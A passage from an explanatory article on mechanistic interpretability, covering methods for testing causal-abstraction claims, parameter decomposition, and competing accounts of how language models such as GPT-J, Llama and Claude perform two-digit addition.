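They then trained nonlinear maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. Their algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John had one variable, the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, it matched a Pythia model with 410 million parameters almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. It also matched two smaller Pythia models with random weights, although these models cannot do the task even after training. The proof assumes that a network can perform the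 task, but the experiments produced matches even in networks that could not.

### Maps with limits and networks without the mechanism

A map that must be linear usually cannot look up $v_2$ from a serial number. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. But requiring linearity assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which is often the point in dispute, and a linear search could not find a variable stored in some other way.

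A compromise is to allow a nonlinear map only if it has a specific form and few parameters. Csordás and colleagues did this when they tested whether small recurrent networks store the order of symbols as shrinking magnitudes. Their account specified in advance how large a change each position needed, so the test could have shown it to be wrong. An account based on a circle or a smooth curve with few parameters can be equally specific.

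Another check is to test the account on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. The map in the invented network likewise works only if someone has entered $v_2$ for every serial number. The new inputs should therefore contain new names, numbers or sentence patterns, not just new combinations of familiar ones.

Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on null baselines, such as models with random weights, and confirming that it does worse on them. In Sutter and colleagues' equality task, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks, so a score of 90 per cent on a trained network would mean little by itself. A stricter check is to fit a map of the same type and size for a rival account, using the same number of training examples. If both accounts then score 95 per cent, the method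 has not distinguished them.

Networks with known algorithms are also useful controls. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test for whether two models use the same algorithm. The test doesn't require knowing which algorithm that is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. Models that are similar by this measure score near 1.

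The test was tried on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the test can tell these algorithms apart. The test is less independent for language models, because someone must first identify a circuit to know which components to alter. It also measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one set of representations into the other.

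### What makes a claim falsifiable

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability research too often built intuitions instead of stating hypotheses that could be proved wrong. They criticised visualisations that only describe a model's behaviour in another form. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take up this argument and ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A researcher making a claim about a feature should name a stable part of the model, predict what changing it will do, and state what result would count as failure.

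Their example of an irreproducible claim is a neuron that leads a translation model to choose the masculine Spanish article "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and more of the same data cannot distinguish the two. Testing the neuron on male nurses and female doctors can. Without that test, a researcher cannot tell whether the model is biased or simply represents the person's gender.

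Fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim after seeing the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds for an account of a small transformer that reads sequences of brackets. The account had to match the transformer's outputs and weights to within fixed errors, and its predictions of the effects of changing or removing a component had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.

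Three of the four thresholds turned out to be impossible to fail. McCann had derived the account from the transformer's own weights, so the weights matched by construction. The method for predicting effects was mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effects, apart from rounding. Only the output threshold was a real test, and the account failed it with an error 1.74 times the limit. When McCann used the account to predict effects in other transformers trained on the same task, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. A threshold is useful only if a false account would probably fail it, so researchers should also check that a deliberately wrong account does fail.

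### Mechanisms in the weights

The circuits so far consist of components such as attention heads, MLPs and neurons, or of features found in activations. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states the aim as finding pieces that add up to the model's weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

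$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta ,$$

where each piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$ reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder.

For every token, a separate network estimates how necessary each piece is. The method then weakens the unnecessary pieces in many combinations and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and others are chosen adversarially to change the output as much as possible. This test is much stricter than deleting all the unnecessary pieces together, because the errors from removing two pieces can cancel when both are gone but not when only one is.

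The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and 205 on a typical token. When Braun and colleagues gave the method between half and four times as many pieces, the number used stayed about the same, whereas the entries in sparse dictionaries keep splitting. This stable count is some evidence for a natural list of mechanisms, though from one small model. But the account is incomplete, because keeping only the necessary pieces made the model predict about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A strong enough adversary could also still wreck the output by changing supposedly unnecessary pieces.

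Searching with an adversary also exposed a weakness in ordinary circuit searches. A search that only had to preserve the model's answers found small, readable circuits, but they often did the task better than the model, with almost perfect accuracy, so they must have left out something the model does. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier literature. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. With an adversary, the search found a circuit of 150 pieces, and worst-case changes to the rest of the model lowered that probability to 0.44.

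Analyzing pieces of the weights instead of features leaves open whether a model computes with discrete features or continuous quantities. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, so rotating a circle requires at least two pieces. The choice of axes is arbitrary, as it is for dictionary entries that span a plane, and only the pair describes the rotation. A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also objected that the method relies on each piece mattering for few tokens, while the most important circuits may be active on many. A reply pointed out that the method had found pieces used on nearly every token, but conceded that separating several circuits that are always active would be difficult for it.

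Researchers must therefore decide which pieces belong together. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ways of grouping them in small networks with known mechanisms. Before the comparison, Mayner predicted that grouping pieces by their effects on the output would work better than grouping those that matter on the same inputs, and stated what result would refute the prediction.

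On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, grouping by shared inputs scored 0.99 and grouping by effects scored −0.01. A planned check on the larger language model was impossible because the text had no document labels, so Mayner reported no verdict on that question. Mayner wrote a separate protocol for a new question before looking at any test results.

### A procedure for comparing two accounts

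For example, there are two accounts of how a model does the Greater-Than task. In the first, the model represents the starting year as a graded quantity and favours every later year. In the second, the model has a separate atom for each starting year, and each atom raises the scores of all later years in proportion to its strength. Both accounts can involve the same edges and predict the same answers to ordinary prompts, so tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality cannot distinguish them.

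The accounts disagree about an activation halfway between those for 1930 and 1950. If the year is a graded quantity, the model should give roughly the scores that it gives for a real prompt about 1940. If each year has its own atom, it should give the average of its scores for 1930 and 1950, so that the years from 1931 to 1950 all get about half the usual boost. A researcher could compare the accounts in five steps:

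1. **State both accounts as calculations that return numbers.** Give them the same edges, the same kind of map and the same number of adjustable parameters. The alternative may also be a dynamical-systems account or a claim that the knowledge is tacit, provided that it predicts a result.
2. **Calculate both predictions from ordinary prompts.** Check that they differ by more than the model's scores vary between similar sentences. If the scores for 1940 are already close to the average of those for 1930 and 1950, choose other years or another test.
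3. **Write down the layer, the prompts and the decision rule.** For example, an account wins only if its error is less than half the other's in two different sets of sentences. If the model treats the halfway point simply as 1930 or as 1950, both accounts have failed. Any other result is no verdict.
4. **Try the rule on networks whose mechanism is known.** It should pick the right account for a network built to use a graded year and for one built with separate atoms, and it should pick neither for a network with random weights. If it does not, change the test before running it on the language model.
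5. **Run the experiment once on sentences and pairs of years not used so far.** Publish the predictions, the result and the verdict together, including when there is no verdict.

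## Three accounts of how language models add numbers

Researchers have studied addition with most of the methods described so far, often in the same few models, so it is a good test of whether different kinds of evidence agree. Most of the experiments use prompts such as "36+59=". GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models treat a small number as one token, so they must produce "95" in a single step rather than digit by digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier explanations into those in which models carry out an algorithm and those in which they match patterns.

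### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with GPT-J's activations for whole numbers. The main component rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99, and other parts of the activation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100,$$

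where $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spring. Here one line goes with four circles, which gives nine quantities in all. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
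| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle is enough to identify 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The smaller circles make this error less likely. Suppose the model gives each candidate $c$ the score $\sum_T \cos(2\pi(95-c)/T)$. With the largest circle alone, 95 beats 94 by 0.002. With all four circles, 95 scores 4 and 94 scores 1.12.

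To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the activations must contain other structure too.

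At the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later MLPs turn it into scores. The researchers concluded that the model uses the Clock algorithm, but they could not find the multiplication of sines and cosines that a rotation requires. Small networks once thought to use that algorithm turned out to work differently, so the evidence for a helix is better than the evidence for rotation. The patching results also matter more than the repeating pattern the researchers started from, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that transformers and linear recurrent networks can have the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 and still differ in how well a probe can read the remainders.

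### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used patching to find a circuit for the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs there produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the correct answer kept 96 per cent of its score. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for a high score.

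They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as "226−68=", and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number left a certain remainder after division. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 36 + 59, a rule for sums from 90 to 99, one for multiples of 5 and one for odd sums would leave only 95.

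By their criterion, 91 per cent of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B followed at least one such rule. The criterion is loose, because it requires an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that most activate a neuron and the prompts the rule covers. The 96 per cent figure does not test the rules, since it comes from running the real components, regardless of how they were labelled.

The ablations do test the rules. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. The researchers also chose neurons separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose rules matched the problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules did not. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at early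 stages of training. The rules therefore predict which neurons the model needs for a problem. Llama had slightly more matching neurons on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support.

### A rough sum and a last digit

Anthropic's researchers traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, using a sparse dictionary trained to imitate the model's MLPs. They found parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another works with last digits, where a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95.

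The last-digit path resembles the addition table that children memorise. A network might need such a table because a neuron that adds one contribution from each number, and is active if the total is above zero, cannot respond to all pairs of digits that sum to 5 and no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits can provide.

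Reversing the sign of the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to match 9 + 9. But the same change to "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the 98 may be partly luck. The 98 also can't simply be the number nearest the rough sum of 92 that ends in 8, because 88 is closer. Features of intermediate precision also contribute to the answer.

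The model also uses the table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the year 1995 in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the year is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### A rule can be a piece of a circle

These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Take a neuron that is active only for numbers ending in 6. Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a remainder rule, and in Claude it would be an input to the addition table. But a neuron can compute this rule from the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Let it add up

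$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-6)}{2}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-6)}{5}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-6)}{10},$$

subtract 0.5, and replace negative results with zero. The sum is 3 for every number that ends in 6 and at most 0.5 for every other whole number, so the neuron follows the rule exactly. It is also one tile of a circle, and nine similar neurons would cover the other last digits.

The activity of real neurons fits this description fairly well. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75 per cent of the model's performance. However, Claude also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and a few repeating waves cannot describe those features.

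*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the study that Gupta and colleagues cited, found the pieces together in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month is six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 to February. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the result of a month question and patched it into an unrelated addition problem. The model then gave the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. That figure includes cases where it answered 114 instead of 14. Patching in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced months.

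The circle of months is present at the word "August". At the last token, where the addition happens, probes found no circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, although layer 18 had already combined the two numbers. Engels and colleagues had shown that changing the circle of weekdays changes the answer. Both results make sense if the circle supplies the starting day or month and the model then adds in ordinary base-10 numbers.

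Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of that layer's total. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study from May 2026, describes the groups as solving small addition problems in parallel, one for each circle.

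Individual neurons look much more like entries in a table. A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activation. For one neuron in the period-5 group, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. Their product acts as the entry "0 + 1" in an addition table for remainders. The neuron then writes a vector in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the whole group's vectors add up to one that points at the answer. The group thus turns narrow input rules into a position on a circle, and the groups for different periods work in parallel. About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs this way on questions about months, weekdays and hours. On plain addition, every neuron's readings respond to both numbers, so the comparison with a table fits less well.

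Steering is weaker evidence than the neuron ablations, although Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering". To change the answer by moving the activation around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and Goodfire's post calls the story incomplete for this reason. The ablations don't require enlarging the circles, but they cover only one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how that model turns 14 into February.

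The same computation can also be divided by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that track the units, tens or hundreds of three-digit sums. As the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, for example, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The intended answer was 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. These groups included on average 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In nearly the same model, Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 neurons per layer, and Feucht and colleagues found 28 that account for most of one layer's contribution to the addition. The size of an addition circuit evidently depends heavily on how researchers select its neurons.

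### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The accounts still make different predictions when taken strictly. In the table, "rotation" means the model adds angles by one rule for all numbers, and "rough sum and table" means it looks up each pair of last digits separately.

| Measurement | Rotation | Many narrow rules | Rough sum and table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one neuron | Slight harm to many sums | Harm to the sums that its rule covers | Harm to one pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9 |
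| Remove one period | All sums blur in the same way | Harm to sums that depend on rules with that period | Losing periods 2, 5 and 10 leaves the size right and the last digit wrong |
| Leave all sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 out of training | The model gets them right anyway | Success if rules about the sum's size and remainder still apply | The table has a blank entry |
| Change the last digit of the result from 1 to 9 in 571 | 569, if the large circle stays put | Depends on which rules change | 569, the nearest number ending in 9 |

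Feucht and colleagues have partly compared removing a neuron with removing a period. Only two of the 28 Llama neurons have period 2, and when they removed both, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. The cosine score predicts this shift. Without the period-2 circle, the lead of 95 over 94 falls from 2.88 to 0.88, while its lead over 93, which is also odd, stays at 2.51. But a set of rules for odd and even sums would produce the same shift.

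A better test would compare sums with the same answer, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, which both make 95 and whose last digits add up to 15. If researchers disable the neurons that matter most for 6 + 9, a model that uses a table should fail on 36 + 59 but not on 37 + 58, whereas if those neurons are part of a rotation, accuracy should drop about equally on both. The neuron that acts as "0 + 1" suggests that Llama would behave more like a table, but with coarser entries, since 6 + 9 and 1 + 4 share an entry when only remainders after division by 5 matter.

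In the last row of the table, every version of the rough-size account predicts a different answer from the separate-digits account. Independent circuits for units and tens would give 579, because nothing about the tens has changed. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by about 79 percentage points. Only about 49 of those points went to answers that combined digits from the two sums, and the other 30 went to other answers. If many of those other answers were numbers like 569, a rough size would explain them.

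In tests on new number ranges, a correct last digit would fit every account, because circles, remainder rules and tables of digits all repeat. Errors in the leading digits are more informative. When Llama answered 114 instead of 14, it behaved as if the patched activation contained only the last two digits, as expected from circles with periods up to 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it adds months.

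### What mistakes reveal

A model that answers 85 instead of 95 might have missed a carry, made a rough estimate that was too low, or had a noisy position on the circle of period 100. The answers 85 and 105 have the highest cosine scores after 95, at 3.81 against 4. Researchers can therefore learn little about the cause from the size of an error alone, and have to look at which problems the model gets wrong.

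Long numbers offer more to measure. A model that writes a sum from left to right must choose each digit before it has written the ones that determine the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity,

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\dots,$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total of the one after it, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11 and nothing follows, then $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1. The model's estimate is slightly noisy, so it should make most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, for instance, an estimate of 1.97 would cross 2 about 27 per cent of the time, and one of 1.51 almost never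 would.

The errors followed this pattern. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer, activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Within each cluster, activations separated by carry, and those with a higher $\Phi$ lay closer to the next digit's cluster. Clusters are expected in the layer just before the model outputs a digit, but the smooth variation between them is harder to explain if the model stores only a carry of 0, 1 or 2.

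Other explanations predict some of the same mistakes. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models predict the carry by looking only one column ahead. This nearly always works for two numbers, because the carry is uncertain only if the next column adds up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits do. It fails more often with more numbers. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 = 808, the tens add up to 9, which suggests no carry, but the units add up to 18, and their carry brings the tens to 10. Here $\Phi$ is 1.08, so a noisy estimate could also produce an error. One could test between the two explanations by keeping the tens at 9 and raising the units to their maximum of 36, which brings $\Phi$ to 1.26. A noisy estimate should then cause fewer errors, while a model that looks only one column ahead should make as many as before.

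*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes to attention, which becomes imprecise when a task involves many similar tokens. Its formula for the error rate also fits cases where the prompt spells out the algorithm. A model that makes errors may therefore still have a correct rule but follow it inaccurately. Accuracy may also depend on the quality of the circles. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a finding by Štefánik and others that a model is more accurate when its representation of the answer follows sine waves more closely.

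### Addition without carrying

Schoolchildren learn to add the units, write down the last digit, carry a 1 if necessary, and move left. None of the accounts of two-digit addition includes this sequence. A model with a rough sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 gets the 9 in 95 without working out that 6 + 9 produces a carry. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had carried the 1. People explain addition this way in the texts that models learn from, but the explanation does not match the features that produced the answer.

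The computation could be symbolic even though it does not involve carrying. A machine can represent each number by its remainders, add each remainder separately and combine the results. Engineers would call this an algorithm, since it has variables and general rules. By this standard, the best evidence for symbolic computation is that Llama uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues also found cases where the model added correctly but gave the wrong final answer. When it failed questions about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of attempts.

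Other results fit a symbolic description less well. When adding months, Llama was always right if the answer fell within the same year, but only 55 per cent of the time if it went past December. It also failed on plain modular sums, which is evidence against a general rule for remainders. McCoy and colleagues fitted a symbolic formula to GPT-OSS, but this does not show which method the model uses, because any of them could start from numbers stored in that way. A more decisive test would leave one pair of last digits out of training. A model that had never seen a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9 could still get 36 + 59 right if it had learned a rule for adding, whether or not that rule used a carry.
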